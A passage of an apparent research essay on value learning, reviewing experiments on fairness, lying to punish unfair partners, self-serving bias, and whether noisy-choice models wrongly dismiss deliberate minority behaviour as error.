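*Empathy Moderates the Effect of Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation* (Brüne, Scheele and colleagues, 2012) sets out two explanations of what the region does. It may restrain selfishness, so that people can turn down money for the sake of a norm, or it may restrain an emotional reaction to unfairness. Knoch and colleagues' result favours the first explanation. So does the brain-imaging study *Power to Punish Norm Violations Affects the Neural Processes*, which found that the region was more active when people rejected unfair offers than when they accepted them, but only if a rejection also cost the proposer money.

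Other evidence favours the second explanation. *Cognitive Control and Individual Differences in Economic Ultimatum Decision-Making* reports that people better at holding back a response in a separate task accepted unequal splits more often. *An Eye for an Eye* describes another stimulation experiment in which disrupting the right DLPFC also increased acceptance. Without the disruption, people rejected unfair offers faster than they accepted them, which suggests rejecting was their first reaction.

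These results are compatible if people have more than one impulse to control. Someone who receives an unfair offer may want both to hit back and to take the money. A delay probably weakens the anger but leaves the money just as attractive. Disrupting the prefrontal region may make it harder to turn down the money on principle. Both make people more likely to accept the offer, but for opposite reasons, so higher acceptance alone doesn't show that people never endorsed punishing.

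In Knoch and colleagues' study, participants accepted more low offers but still judged them unfair. A value learner that observed only the acceptances might infer that they had come to think low offers were fair.

In all these experiments, the responders punished within the rules. A delay could affect lying differently, because it gives people time to think about their own honesty as well as the wrong done to them. Their anger might fade while their guilt grows, or they might invent better excuses.

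### Is reflective approval enough?

If the recipient of 2 shekels calms down, understands that the sender will never learn of the lie, and still approves of it, then the lie reflects a value the recipient endorses. Whether an assistant should help with the lie is a separate question.

The economist John Harsanyi defended a preference-based form of utilitarianism in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behaviour* (1977). He held that a person's true preferences are the ones they would have if they knew the relevant facts, reasoned with great care and were in a suitable state of mind to choose, which is close to the definition of an endorsed value. But he excluded antisocial preferences, such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice, when calculating what is good for society. He argued that utilitarians care about other people's preferences out of goodwill, and that goodwill towards one person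 cannot oblige anyone to help that person hurt another.

On this view, an assistant should ignore a user's wish to see a stingy sender suffer, even if the user has thought about it carefully. It could still respect a wish to uphold a norm of fair sharing. Both wishes can lead to the same false report, so the assistant would have to know the user's motive before it could apply this rule.

Harsanyi's exclusion arguably covers too much. It rules out resentment, but resentment of cheats may help keep people cooperating, as Fehr and Gächter's experiments suggest. Harsanyi's defenders could reply that the rule should exclude only the wish to harm someone for its own sake, and allow harm as a means to fairness. But many punishers probably have both motives, and may not know how strong each one is.

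Critics can also object that the exclusion is a moral judgement that doesn't come from anyone's preferences. A theory meant to respect what people want has to decide which wants count, and the people it overrules may disagree. A utilitarian could instead count hostile preferences and expect the victim's interests to outweigh them. That works when one recipient wants to take 4 shekels from one sender, but it fails when a large crowd would enjoy seeing one person ruined, which is the kind of case that makes an exclusion attractive.

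For rule-breaking enforcement, I think the exclusion also leaves something out.

 A person who sincerely wants fair outcomes and bears nobody any ill will passes Harsanyi's test, even if they lie to get those outcomes.

A norm can also do harm when nobody is malicious. Researchers in Melbourne had 232 students play a public goods game in groups of four, modified so that contributing no longer helped the group. In one version, each unit contributed returned a quarter of a unit to every member, so the group got back exactly what it put in. In the other, each unit returned a fifth to every member, so the group lost 20% of everything it contributed and did best by contributing nothing.

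Players who could fine each other still contributed more. In the first version, they gave an average of 5.6 of a possible 20 units per round, compared with 1.6 among players who could not. In the wasteful version, they gave 3.4 units, compared with 0.7. As in ordinary public goods games, high contributors imposed most of the fines and low contributors received most of them. The extra contributions in the wasteful version cost each player 10.8 units over 20 rounds, not counting the fines.

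The researchers then asked 115 people to guess how most others would rate each possible contribution in the wasteful version. More than half guessed "very inappropriate" for contributing nothing. Players seem to have applied a familiar rule about fairness or generosity to a game where following it made the group poorer.

This experiment shows that people can approve of a harmful norm and punish others to enforce it. It is weaker evidence that they would do so after reflection. Some of the 115 people saw how a real group had played before they gave their ratings. They tended to be less harsh about contributing nothing, although the difference was statistically reliable only for the game without punishment. Approval may weaken when people see a norm's effects, so a test of endorsement should ensure that they have the relevant facts.

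### Four checks and how they mislead

A learner or an experimenter could check for endorsement in at least four ways, and each can give the wrong answer in either direction:

| Check | How a bias could pass | How an endorsed value could fail |
|---|---|---|
| The person still approves after a delay | They hold a grudge or don't want to admit a mistake | They have lost interest or now want the money more |
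| Spectators approve | The spectators share the anger or follow a harmful norm | The spectators have a different view of fairness |
| The person would act openly | They want to impress an audience | They fear a fine or retaliation |
| The person accepts the same act when others do it to them | They don't expect it ever to happen | They resent even a penalty they think is just |

Spectators can be emotional or biased even though they have no money at stake. *Anger and disgust shape judgments of social sanctions across cultures* (2024) found the effect its title describes, and some self-serving views of fairness persist even when people judge as spectators. *Evaluation of third-party punishment depends on its type and severity* (Seubert and Böckler, 2025) found that observers prefer milder punishments and ones that match the offence. If this extends to lies, spectators may excuse a lie told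 to a liar more readily than the same lie told to someone who was merely stingy.

Openness is an awkward test for a lie, because a lie no longer works if the liar admits it to the person it is meant to deceive. The liar can only be open with someone else, or afterwards. Dimant and Gesche's experiment came close to such a test. After reporters had stated their die rolls, they learned that another participant would see what they had done and could fine them for exaggerating, and they could then revise their reports. The reports fell by 0.44 on average but stayed 0.46 above the true rolls, so about half of the exaggeration remained. Because the reporters learned about the observer and the fine at the same time, the fall could reflect shame or just caution about the fine. By contrast, Čellárová and Stäbler cite a 2018 experiment by Kamei in which people punished more when another punisher was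 watching.

People often object to punishment that they approve of in general. In *Anti-Social Norms* (Fergusson, Guerra and Robinson, 2024), Colombian students divided money while an onlooker could punish an unfair split. In one version, a punished student could reply with "don't be a toad", a local way of telling people to mind their own business. About 80% of the players thought it appropriate for onlookers to punish unfairness, and about as many thought the reply inappropriate. Yet close to a third of those who divided the money used the reply at least once when punished. Allowing the reply made onlookers punish less and removed the gain in fairness that punishment had produced.

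The senders who objected may have disapproved of punishment all along, since people who split money unfairly are not representative of the players. But people can also resent a fine they think is just, as many drivers do with speeding tickets. It is therefore better to ask people, before they know their role, which rule they would accept. Knowing the role can affect the answer. In Čellárová and Stäbler's study, the people assigned to be dictators gave the lowest figures for what a dictator should share.

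An experimenter could apply all four checks to the task that Leib and colleagues used. Before learning their role, participants would say whether a recipient may misreport the die to cut a stingy sender's pay. A day after the task, each recipient would have a chance to correct their reports, with a reminder that the sender would never learn of them. Some recipients would also have to explain their reports to spectators who could not fine them. If a recipient had approved of such misreporting in advance, kept the false reports and defended them, that would be much better evidence of an endorsed value than the original lie. If the experimenter also offered an honest way to take the same 4 shekels from the sender, a recipient who switched to it would show that they endorsed the penalty but not the lie.

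## Is rule-breaking enforcement a self-serving bias, and how would that be checked?

Someone who lies to correct a split may sincerely think it unfair, but only because it left them worse off. According to the bias explanation, people who break rules to enforce fairness often start from a self-serving judgment of what is fair, so a lie that benefits them looks like a correction. Asking whether they still approve of the lie after reflection is a poor test for this bias, because people can reflect for a whole day without considering the other side.

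### How a sense of fairness drifts

In 1979, the psychologists Messick and Sentis asked people what would be fair pay for 10 hours of work if someone else had received $25 for 7 hours of the same work. At the same hourly rate, the answer is $35.71. When participants imagined that they had worked the 10 hours themselves, they said $35.24 on average. When they imagined that the other person had, they said $30.29, about halfway between equal total pay and equal hourly rates. Both rules are reasonable standards of fairness, so participants could reach a convenient answer without giving up on fairness, just by giving more weight to the rule that favored them.

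The money in that study was imaginary, but *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) describes an earlier experiment by Van Avermaet that used real money. Participants filled in a questionnaire, received $7 and an envelope addressed to another participant, and kept what they considered their share. Those who had worked twice as long as the other person and completed twice as many sections kept $4.68, almost exactly the two-thirds that a proportional split would give them. Those who had done half as much kept $3.33, although a proportional split would have given them $2.33. Nobody had told them to take a fair share, so greed may explain some of the excess, but a purely greedy person would have kept all $7.

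People can reach such judgments in good faith. Thompson and Loewenstein suggest that people may notice facts selectively, remember more of those that help their case, or give those more weight. In a 1954 study by Hastorf and Cantril, students from Princeton and Dartmouth watched a film of a rough football game between their universities. The Princeton students counted more than twice as many fouls by Dartmouth as by their own team, while the Dartmouth students counted about the same number on each side. Similarly, a recipient who finds 2 shekels in an envelope may focus on how easily the sender could have split the money equally and give little thought to whether the sender owed them anything.

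Thompson and Loewenstein tested whether such differences make people act against their own interests. They paired 42 business students as union and management negotiators and gave both sides the same description of a wage dispute. Before negotiating, each student estimated what wage a neutral third party would consider fair. The union side's estimates averaged $10.61 and management's averaged $10.46. The difference was worth $600,000 to the union and $750,000 to management. The average strike lasted 7.4 days, and a seven-day strike cost the union $595,000 and management $1,435,000. Pairs who disagreed more about the fair wage had longer strikes. In a second experiment, negotiators remembered more of the facts that favoured their own side, and those with more lopsided memories also had more lopsided views of fairness.

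### The plaintiff and the defendant

A link between biased views and long strikes doesn't show that bias prolongs strikes, because stubborn people might both exaggerate what they deserve and refuse to settle. In 1995, Babcock, Loewenstein, Issacharoff and Camerer addressed this problem by varying when people learned which side they were on. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes the design.

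Pairs of participants read the same 27 pages about a motorcyclist who was suing a driver for $100,000. They guessed how much a judge had awarded, with a $1 bonus for coming within $5,000, and said what settlement would be fair. They then had 30 minutes to agree on a settlement, and both sides paid legal fees for every five minutes of delay. If they couldn't agree, the plaintiff received the judge's award of $30,560. Some pairs learned who was the plaintiff and who was the defendant before reading the case, and others learned this only after reading it and writing down their judgments. Everyone knew their role while negotiating, so any difference between the groups had to come from already knowing it when they read the evidence.

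Pairs who knew their roles from the start failed to settle more often. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment in a computer laboratory and found a much smaller effect in the same direction. Their Bayesian analysis gave most of the credibility to a model with no effect. They still call the replication successful, which seems generous. They also found that participants' self-serving weighing of the legal arguments accounted for the whole effect. This would support the idea that people overweight convenient facts, but it is hard to put much trust in an explanation of an effect that may be close to zero.

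There is broader evidence for the bias than for its effect on settlements. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a field study that found the bias among real negotiators, from teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania. But Autor notes that the study was not an experiment and that some of the negotiators' answers may have been strategic.

### Listing the weaknesses of one's own case

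In *Creating Convergence*, Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997) used the same lawsuit to test a remedy. Their participants were 98 business students whose course grades depended on the outcome. After reading the case, half of the pairs received a short note explaining that people often overlook the weaknesses in their own case and asking the students to list the weaknesses in theirs. The other pairs continued without the note.

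| | No list | Listed their own weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs | 26 | 23 |
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Plaintiff's prediction of the award minus defendant's | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Five-minute rounds needed | 4.1 | 2.4 |
| Legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |

Nine pairs failed to settle without the list, and only one failed with it. The remaining gap between the predictions was small enough to be due to chance.

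In the researchers' earlier work, just telling people about the bias changed neither its size nor the number of settlements. People who had heard about the bias expected their opponents to have it but seemed to think they didn't have it themselves. An assistant that asked its user "Could you be biased here?" would therefore learn very little from a sincere "no".

Besides the request for a list, the note included a warning to plaintiffs that awards are often lower than they expect, and to defendants that awards are often higher, so both sides knew which way to adjust their predictions. Information alone had failed before, so the listing probably caused most of the effect, but the experiment did not separate its effect from that of the warning. The results also concern predictions of a judge's award, and someone can correct a prediction without changing their mind about what is fair.

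### When luck decides who has the advantage

Richer people tend to support less redistribution, but they may have held that view before they became rich. An experimenter can rule this out by assigning the advantage at random. Amasino, Pace and van der Weele (2023), in *Self-serving Bias in Redistribution Choices*, did this in an experiment modelled on one the economist James Konow published in 2000.

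Participants worked online on tasks such as logic puzzles. A random draw then gave half of them three times as much per correct answer as the other half. The next day, 600 participants each divided a series of pots of money that they had produced with someone on the other pay rate. They then divided pots that two other people, one on each rate, had produced. These later divisions did not affect their own earnings.

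If two people each give 10 correct answers, the one on the high rate has produced 75% of the money in the pot. Splitting the pot equally or by correct answers gives each of them 50%. Only a split by money produced, which the researchers call libertarian, gives the lucky person 75%.

Lucky participants kept 61.6% of the pots they had helped to produce, and unlucky ones kept 51.0%. When they divided other people's money, lucky participants gave 55.8% to the person on the high rate and unlucky ones gave 52.2%. After adjustment for age, politics and other characteristics, lucky participants allocated 10.0 percentage points more to the high-rate person than unlucky ones did when they had a stake, and 3.4 points more when they had none. About a third of the difference remained when participants had nothing to gain, as Konow had also found in his smaller experiment.

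Participants' opinions about fairness also shifted. On a scale from 1 to 4, lucky participants rated the libertarian split as more appropriate than unlucky ones did (2.75 against 2.54) and the equal split as less appropriate (2.48 against 2.66). Both groups rated a split by correct answers highest, and their ratings of it did not reliably differ. Amasino and colleagues found that the shift in people's own views explained most of the difference in how they divided other people's money. Beliefs about what others consider fair or who had worked better explained little.

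The participants knew that luck affects other people's views of fairness, and even overestimated how much. But this awareness was not reliably related to how they divided the money themselves. Similarly, the litigants in the earlier experiments expected bias only from their opponents.

Everyone in this experiment divided their own pots first, so some may have later favoured people like themselves to justify what they had already taken. *Egocentric Norm Adoption* (Neuber, 2021) removed this motive. Its 372 participants, mostly German university students, were placed in pairs around a virtual circle, and each pair made decisions about the next. Participants could not affect their own pay and had no earlier selfish choice to defend. But they all knew that others would make the same kind of decision about them, and a random draw had determined which principle would benefit them.

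In one decision, participants chose between equality and a larger total. The options ranged from 200 points for each player to 990 for one and 10 for the other. Participants who would benefit if others chose a larger total typically gave one player 775 points and the other 110. Those who would benefit from equality typically gave 585 and 150. The pattern was similar when participants chose between equality and rewarding the person who had earned the money. The effects were 0.37 and 0.47 standard deviations, which is substantial for a role that participants had held for only a few minutes.

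Participants could also earn money by guessing what others had chosen, and their guesses were biased in the same direction as their decisions. Neuber concludes that more than half of the bias was unconscious, since people who knowingly favoured their own side would have had no reason to expect others to choose the same way. This is plausible but not certain, because people often assume that others will choose as they did, even when their own choice was deliberate.

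These experiments weaken the case for treating spectators as unbiased. Amasino and colleagues' participants were spectators when they divided other people's money, but they still leaned towards the standard that had favoured them. Neuber also cites a Norwegian study in which teenage spectators from better-off families were less egalitarian than those from poorer ones. A learner that checks its user's sense of fairness against a panel of spectators should therefore find out what positions those spectators have been in. People who feel underpaid may excuse an underpaid person's lie for the same reason the liar does.

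### Rules that people remember when they are angry

People's views of a rule can shift in the same way as their views of fair pay. In *Doesn't everybody jaywalk?*, Wylie and Gantman (2023) studied phantom rules, their term for official rules that people often break and authorities seldom enforce, such as the ban on jaywalking.

In the first experiment, 409 participants watched an allocator divide 5 points with a receiver in each of five rounds. Participants believed the allocator was a person, but it was a computer program. The rules banned fractional offers, but participants learned that earlier observers had usually allowed them. The allocator made one fractional offer. Participants could then declare the game valid, which tripled the payouts, or invalid, which left the allocator with nothing and cost the participant and the receiver their bonus. Participants were more likely to declare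 the game invalid if the allocator had kept an average of 3.9 points per round than if it had kept only 1.3 (p = 0.007), although the fractional offer broke the same rule in both cases.

A learner that took these decisions at face value would infer that the participants cared about fractions, when they were probably objecting to selfishness, which broke no rule of the game. By enforcing a valid rule selectively, they broke the norm that rules should apply equally to everyone. They also gave up money to do it, so if this is a bias, it serves their wish to punish rather than their financial interest. However, the comparison was with a very generous allocator, so leniency towards generous people may explain part of the difference.

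In another experiment, 207 people read stories about minor offences, such as a man using marijuana in a park. When the offender had also done something bad but legal, such as trying to provoke a stranger, 60% wanted the police to step in, compared with 44% when he hadn't. People also rated the minor offence itself as more wrong in that case. In a further experiment, people wanted the police slightly less often if a bystander had criticised the offender for the other behaviour and he had looked remorseful, perhaps because they needed the rule less once somebody had dealt with their real complaint.

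A less suspicious explanation is that a man who provokes strangers may well cause more trouble, so wanting the police to talk to him could be sensible, and remorse makes further trouble less likely. Wylie and Gantman accept that this probably plays some part, but they found that people's ratings of the offence predicted their wish for police involvement better than their ratings of the offender did. It is also unclear whether the effect is particular to seldom-enforced rules. When 310 people judged both these and more serious laws, bad behaviour affected their views of moral wrongness more for the seldom-enforced rules, but the corresponding difference for punishment was not statistically significant (p = 0.061).

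Unlike these observers, someone who misreports a die roll to punish a stingy sender sets aside a rule they would normally respect. If anger can make a trivial rule seem important, it may also lead people to dismiss a rule that matters. This is an extrapolation, because Wylie and Gantman did not study people deciding whether to break a rule themselves.

### Testing for the bias

The most direct test is to compare how people judge the same rule-breaking from each role. Suppose pairs of people do equally good work, but chance decides who gets $3 and who gets $10. An experimenter then asks everyone whether it is acceptable for the underpaid person to report a red signal as green to take some of the other's money, as in the task that Galeotti and colleagues used. If 60% of the underpaid people say yes but only 25% of the overpaid people do, then, apart from sampling error, the opinions of at least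 35% of people depend on their role. Another group could answer before learning their roles. If 35% of them say yes, being underpaid has raised approval by 25 percentage points and being overpaid has lowered it by 10.

Three other checks follow from the experiments above:

| Check | What the bias reading predicts | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the roles | People approve of the lie more often when it would help them | Both sides approve equally often |
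| Remove the gain | People rarely lie if the money goes to a charity | They lie about as often for the charity |
| Randomise the advantage and vary when people learn of it | People who know their role before they think about the case favour themselves more | The timing makes no difference |
| Have people argue the other side | People lie less after listing the weaknesses of their own case | They lie just as often |

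People lie more after unfair treatment when they gain from lying, which fits a self-serving bias. Removing that gain is a less conclusive test than it seems, because a bias can outlast the gain that produced it. This happened when participants in Amasino and colleagues' study went on to make decisions about other people's money. A test should therefore exclude personal gain from the start, before participants have a reason to adopt a convenient view. Even then, lying can benefit them by soothing their pride.

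A finding of no difference counts against the bias only if the experiment was large enough to detect one. In Amasino and colleagues' study, participants' ratings of the libertarian split shifted by about 0.22 standard deviations. An experiment needs a little over 300 people in each role to have an 80% chance of detecting a shift of that size. Galeotti and colleagues' first experiment had 82 custodians in total.

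Arguing the other side can also introduce a new bias. Stark and Milyavsky cite earlier findings that lawyers and law students tend to make self-serving judgments of fairness when they represent a client. A recipient asked to argue for the sender might likewise become too sympathetic to the sender. Asking recipients to list the weaknesses of their own case is probably safer, because they wouldn't be trying to win an argument for the sender. A comparison group should write a list of similar length about something else, since the pause alone might calm people down.

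The strongest evidence against a self-serving bias would come from people who break a rule at their own expense. In Galeotti and colleagues' first experiment, no custodian was overpaid relative to the owner for the work each had done. A further experiment could give $10 to a custodian who had worked badly and $3 to an owner who had worked well. If the custodian then reported green signals as red, each lie would leave $0.60 with the underpaid owner, so greed could not explain the lying. If overpaid custodians did this about as often as underpaid ones lied in their own favour, fairness would be a much better explanation than self-interest.

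The underpaid custodians' complaint may have been reasonable. They had done better work for less pay, and both lucky and unlucky participants in Amasino and colleagues' experiment thought that rewarding correct answers was the fairest rule. If the custodians were biased, their bias was more likely about whether deserving more pay justified lying to get it. An experimenter should therefore ask separately whether the pay was fair and whether the lie was justified.

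### Does "bias" presuppose a standard of fairness?

Babcock and colleagues define a bias as a pattern of judgment that systematically departs from a normative rule. Predictions in the lawsuit could be checked against the judge's actual award, but nobody has established the fair pay for the 10 hours of work in Messick and Sentis's study. A critic could therefore say that experimenters who call a fairness judgment biased are only comparing it with their own opinion.

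Identifying inconsistency across roles doesn't require an outside standard of fairness. Neuber uses "bias" for systematic differences in behaviour that have no normative justification, without deciding which behaviour is right. Similarly, we don't need to know the fair price of 10 hours' work to see that it can't be $35.24 when I do the work and $30.29 when you do it. This assumes only that fairness doesn't depend on which of the two people you are, which most people accept when they call something fair and not merely good for them.

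The critic can answer that some differences between roles are legitimate. The victim of a theft may forgive the thief, but a bystander has no right to do so on the victim's behalf. Perhaps, similarly, only people who have suffered an injustice have a right to retaliate. The role-swap test should therefore ask everyone about the same rule, such as whether an underpaid person may lie, rather than what they themselves would do. If underpaid people have such a right, overpaid people should be able to recognise it too.

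However, a consistent view can still be mistaken. Someone who believes that anybody may lie to get even, including to them, will pass the test. So will a population in which both sides enjoy revenge equally. The test can detect a bias towards one's own side but not a mistake that both sides share.

Comparing judgments across roles also doesn't show which of two inconsistent judgments to keep. Messick and Sentis's participants could have become consistent by claiming less for themselves or by paying other people more. To choose, a learner needs a further normative assumption, for example that opinions count for more if people form them before they know their role. When different people hold the two roles, the result describes only the group. Even if an assistant knows that 35 in 100 opinions depend on role, it can't tell whether its user's opinion is one of them. For that, it would need to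 know how the same user judges a similar lie when somebody else is underpaid and the user loses the money.

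## Is rule-breaking enforcement noise, and how would that be checked?

If only a minority of people break rules to enforce fairness, a learner that assumes noisy choice will tend to treat their behaviour as noise, even if they do it deliberately and consistently. The noisy-choice formula gives every option some probability, so it can account for a rare act without assuming a motive.

### How a minority disappears

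In the second experiment by Leib and colleagues, 10 of the 41 recipients with an unfair share consistently lied to cut the dictator's pay. Suppose a learner sees one report from each of the 41: a harmful lie from each of those 10 and an honest report from everyone else. It fits a single reward function to the whole group. With two options, the noisy-choice formula becomes:

P(lie) = 1 / (1 + exp(β × gap))

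The gap is how much higher honesty scores than lying. The formula reproduces the observed share of 10/41 (24.4%) exactly when β × gap = ln(31/10), or about 1.13. The learner then infers that all 41 people prefer honesty by 1.13/β and that 10 of them made a mistake. Reports from thousands more people in the same proportion would not change this result.

The learner infers a larger gap for a rarer act. If only 10% of people lied, β × gap would be 2.20, and the learner would infer that everyone disliked lying more, even though the few who lied might care intensely about doing so. An act that costs money is even easier to dismiss as noise, because a preference for money already explains its low score.

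A second report from each person can expose the error. Suppose the 10 enforcers lie 90% of the time and the other 31 people lie by accident about 3% of the time. The overall rate is still 24.4%, but the two accounts now predict different results:

| Harmful lies in two reports | People expected if all 41 are equally noisy | People expected if 10 are steady enforcers |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 2.4 | 8.1 |
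| One | 15.1 | 3.7 |
| None | 23.4 | 29.1 |

The same thing happens with real data. In *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2018) had Swiss students make 117 choices between two ways of dividing money with a stranger, and fitted the noisy-choice formula to their choices. Modelled as one average person, the students were mildly generous, even towards people who had more. Yet at some prices up to 20% of students paid to reduce the stranger's money. The single-person model could explain these choices only as random error.

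Bruhin and colleagues then let the model sort students into groups with different preferences. The model identified the minority only when it used three groups rather than two. This minority, about 10% of students, would spend 78 cents to take $1 from someone who was ahead of them. They did not reliably respond to whether the other person had treated them unkindly, so they seem to have disliked being behind rather than wanted to punish unfairness. So even when an act isn't noise, the person may not have been trying to enforce fairness.

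### Do the errors point both ways?

Leib and colleagues identified harmers with a symmetry test, which checked whether each person's wrong answers leaned one way more than expected by chance. A typical participant got about 36 of the 96 relevant answers wrong. At the usual 5% level, at least 25 of those 36 errors would have to be in the same direction for the result to be significant.

The test would mislabel at most 2.5% of careless but honest people as harmers, or about one of the 41 recipients with an unfair share, but it labeled 10 of them as harmers. In the third experiment, it labeled 12 of 119, where chance would produce at most about three. Harmful lying was uncommon, but carelessness can't explain most of it.

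Someone who misreads the screen should usually report the number on the neighbouring die, but 37% of the wrong answers were some other number. Participants reported a 6, which paid the dictator the most, in about 6% of trials whatever the neighbouring die showed, but they reported a 1 in no more than 3% of trials when the neighbouring die showed something else. Many of the wrong 6s were probably deliberate lies to help the dictator.

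A person who makes five or fewer errors can't fail the symmetry test, because even five errors in the same direction have a two-sided p-value of 0.06. A recipient who told five harmful lies and made no other errors would therefore count as inconsistent. A liar can also add a few errors in the other direction to pass the test, as Galeotti and colleagues suspected some of their custodians of doing.

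The test also needs a task in which people can err in both directions. In a game where players can take money from others but never give them any, every mistake looks like punishment.

### Do the errors follow the unfairness?

If wrong answers were noise, their direction should not depend on how badly someone had been treated. But in Leib and colleagues' second experiment, the share of recipients' wrong answers that helped the dictator was 2.6 percentage points higher for each extra shekel the recipients received (p = 0.008). The direction of the errors did not change over the course of the task, so boredom and fatigue are unlikely explanations.

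Unfair treatment may also upset people and make them careless, so an increase in errors after a stingy offer would be weak evidence of a motive. A shift in the direction of the errors is much stronger evidence, because an upset person who merely stops concentrating has no reason to misread the dice downwards.

### Does the price matter?

People usually buy less of something they want when its price rises, but price has little effect on how often someone presses the wrong key by accident. In *Do Non-strategic Sanctions Obey the Law of Demand?*, Anderson and Putterman (2003) tested whether people punish less when punishing costs more. Their 216 students played five rounds of a public goods game in groups of three and never met the same person twice. The price of removing one experimental dollar from another player varied at random between nothing and $1.20.

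Players removed an average of more than $3 from each group member when punishment was free, $1.62 when it cost 10 cents per dollar removed, and $0.49 when it cost 60 cents. They also removed more from people who had contributed less. At a price of 30 cents per dollar, the predicted fine rose from $0.43 for someone $2 below the average contribution to $0.73 for someone $4 below it.

The fall in demand rules out only errors that ignore cost. The noisy-choice formula predicts that mistakes become rarer as they become more expensive, because a costlier option scores lower. A player who cared only about money and sometimes punished by mistake would therefore also punish less as the price rose.

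The free rounds are a better test, and random error cannot produce the pattern seen in them. When punishment costs nothing, a player who cares only about money is indifferent between all the possible fines, so the formula predicts that each is equally likely, whoever the target is. But players chose a fine of zero in 127 of the 288 free decisions, when it was usually one of more than ten options. When they did punish, they concentrated on free-riders. The predicted fine was $3.26 for someone $2 below the average and $4.58 for someone $4 below it.

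People who ignore the price of punishing may still punish for a reason. *The demand for punishment* (Carpenter, 2006) reports a similar experiment with 72 students, in which removing one unit from another player cost between 0.25 and 4 units. Overall, a 1% rise in price reduced punishment by about 0.8%. People who contributed little but punished other free-riders responded most to price. Those who contributed well and punished free-riders showed no reliable response to price, but they punished worse free-riders more heavily. A learner that treated indifference to price as a sign of noise would dismiss the punishments given by the people who seemed most committed to the norm.

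Both experiments studied punishment that the rules allowed. To run the same test on lies, an experimenter could charge recipients a varying amount for each report below the true number. Lying should be free in some rounds, and some rounds should follow a fair split. If recipients under-report mainly after unfair splits, even when lying is free, and do so less as the price rises, noise would be a poor explanation.

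### Do the same people do it again?

If harmful choices are random, the people who make them today should be no more likely than anyone else to make them later. Bruhin and colleagues repeated their experiment after three months, and 76% of the 160 students stayed in the same group. Given the group sizes, about 42% would have done so if students had moved between groups at random.

The group of students who paid to cut other people's money was the least stable. Of the students in this group at the second session, 56.5% had been in it at the first, compared with about 10% if students had moved between groups at random. The model predicted that these students would never repay a stranger's trust in another game, but they often did when it was fairly cheap. Their wish to cut other people's money seems to be real but to depend on the situation.

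In *The Fundamental Properties, Stability and Predictive Power of Distributional Preferences*, Fehr, Epper and Senn (2023) followed 467 people in Switzerland from 2017 to 2020 and found the same three groups in both years. People who mostly equalised payoffs went from 48% of the sample to 45%, altruistic people from 42% to 39%, and mostly selfish people from 10% to 16%. Similar group sizes are weaker evidence of stable preferences than individuals staying in the same group, because people could swap groups without changing the totals.

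The groups also helped predict choices that the researchers had not used to fit the model. A model with three groups predicted 67–73% of these choices exactly, and in every sample it predicted more of them than a model of one average person did. If the differences between the groups had been noise, they would not have improved predictions of new choices.

The largest group in Fehr and colleagues' experiment was willing to pay to reduce the money of people who had more, but only a small minority of Bruhin and colleagues' students did this. The two experiments offered different choices, and Fehr and colleagues always included an equal split in the choices they used to identify the groups, which may explain part of the difference. But students are also an unusual population. A learner trained only on students could treat deliberate behavior by nearly half of the wider public as error.

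Stable rule-breaking can come from a bias as well as a value, since people can have the same bias for years. It can also come from some kinds of mistakes, since a person who has misunderstood the rules may make the same mistake every time.

### When people misunderstand the game

Noise is sometimes the right explanation. Bruhin and colleagues excluded 14 of their 174 students because their choices were very inconsistent. These students switched back and forth between the two options as the price of changing the other person's money rose steadily. Their estimated β was close to zero, so their choices are almost no evidence of what they wanted.

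Misunderstanding may be much more common than this in public goods games. *Is intuition really cooperative?* tested whether people knew which contribution was best for themselves and which was best for the group. Only 43% answered both questions correctly after short instructions. Longer instructions with numerical examples lowered the figure to 32%.

Researchers can also detect confusion by having people play with computers. A computer doesn't benefit from a contribution, so a player who understands the game and wants to help others has no reason to give it anything. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* reports that most participants showed confusion when playing with computers. Contributions fell most when players could see their own earnings, which suggests many had been giving by mistake and stopped as they learned.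 More than half said they were trying to make as much money as possible for themselves.

Other researchers dispute how much confusion matters. In two experiments, Wang and colleagues made participants answer a quiz correctly before playing, and reported that only 2.5% and 4% misunderstood the game. In *Confusion remains an important issue in public goods game experiments*, Strømland, Koppel and colleagues (2024) reply that 74% of the participants in the second experiment got an older comprehension question wrong after passing the quiz. In *Insufficient evidence to conclude that confusion cannot explain cooperative behavior*, Fosgaard and Wengström (2024) add that Wang and colleagues had no comparison group with a shorter quiz, so they could not show that better instruction had reduced confusion.

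*Increasing benefits in one-time public goods does not promote cooperation* also argues against confusion as an explanation, because contributions were not spread evenly over the possible amounts and only 2.8% of participants said they had not fully understood the task. Neither fact rules out confusion, because someone who doesn't understand a game may pick half or all of the money rather than a random amount, and confused people often don't know they are confused.

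The estimates vary so much mainly because the researchers measure understanding in different ways. Even the lower estimates are for people who had just answered detailed questions about the rules. People whose behaviour an AI system observes in ordinary life will rarely have done that.

Confusion can bias value learning because players' mistakes don't always cancel out. A player who wants to keep everything should contribute nothing, so such a player can only err by contributing too much, which looks like generosity. A learner that treated these contributions as generous would overestimate how much people care about the group. It might also misread the players who contribute little, some of whom have only understood the game sooner.

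These studies measured contributions, and people may understand punishment better. An experimenter could check this by letting people pay to fine a computer when they know it loses nothing. If they fined it, that would suggest confusion, although some might enjoy venting their anger.

### Are fines on generous people mistakes?

Antisocial punishment looks like a good candidate for noise, since it hits people who have done nothing wrong. In Anderson and Putterman's experiment, 23% of all fines fell on the group's highest contributor or someone tied for highest. Players never met again, so they couldn't direct revenge at whoever had fined them earlier.

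But random error can't easily explain all of these fines. If there were no ties, random fines in groups of three would hit the highest contributor a third of the time, so about 70% of all punishment would have to be random to account for the whole 23%. Ties would reduce that figure, but if a large share of the fines were random, they probably wouldn't have followed price and free-riding so closely.

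Anderson and Putterman also found that about 22% of players punished heavily with little regard for what the target had contributed, at least when punishment cost money. These players still bought less punishment when it became more expensive, so their behaviour was not random. It would fit a wish to get ahead of the other players, which *Punishment* treats as a common motive.

The noise explanation is more plausible for the four students in Carpenter's experiment who contributed little and punished cooperators. Their fines did not reliably vary with the price of fining, the target's contribution or anything else he measured. But they made only 56 decisions, 12 of them fines, so he could easily have missed a pattern. Carpenter suggests that they may have wanted to tell generous players they were being foolish.

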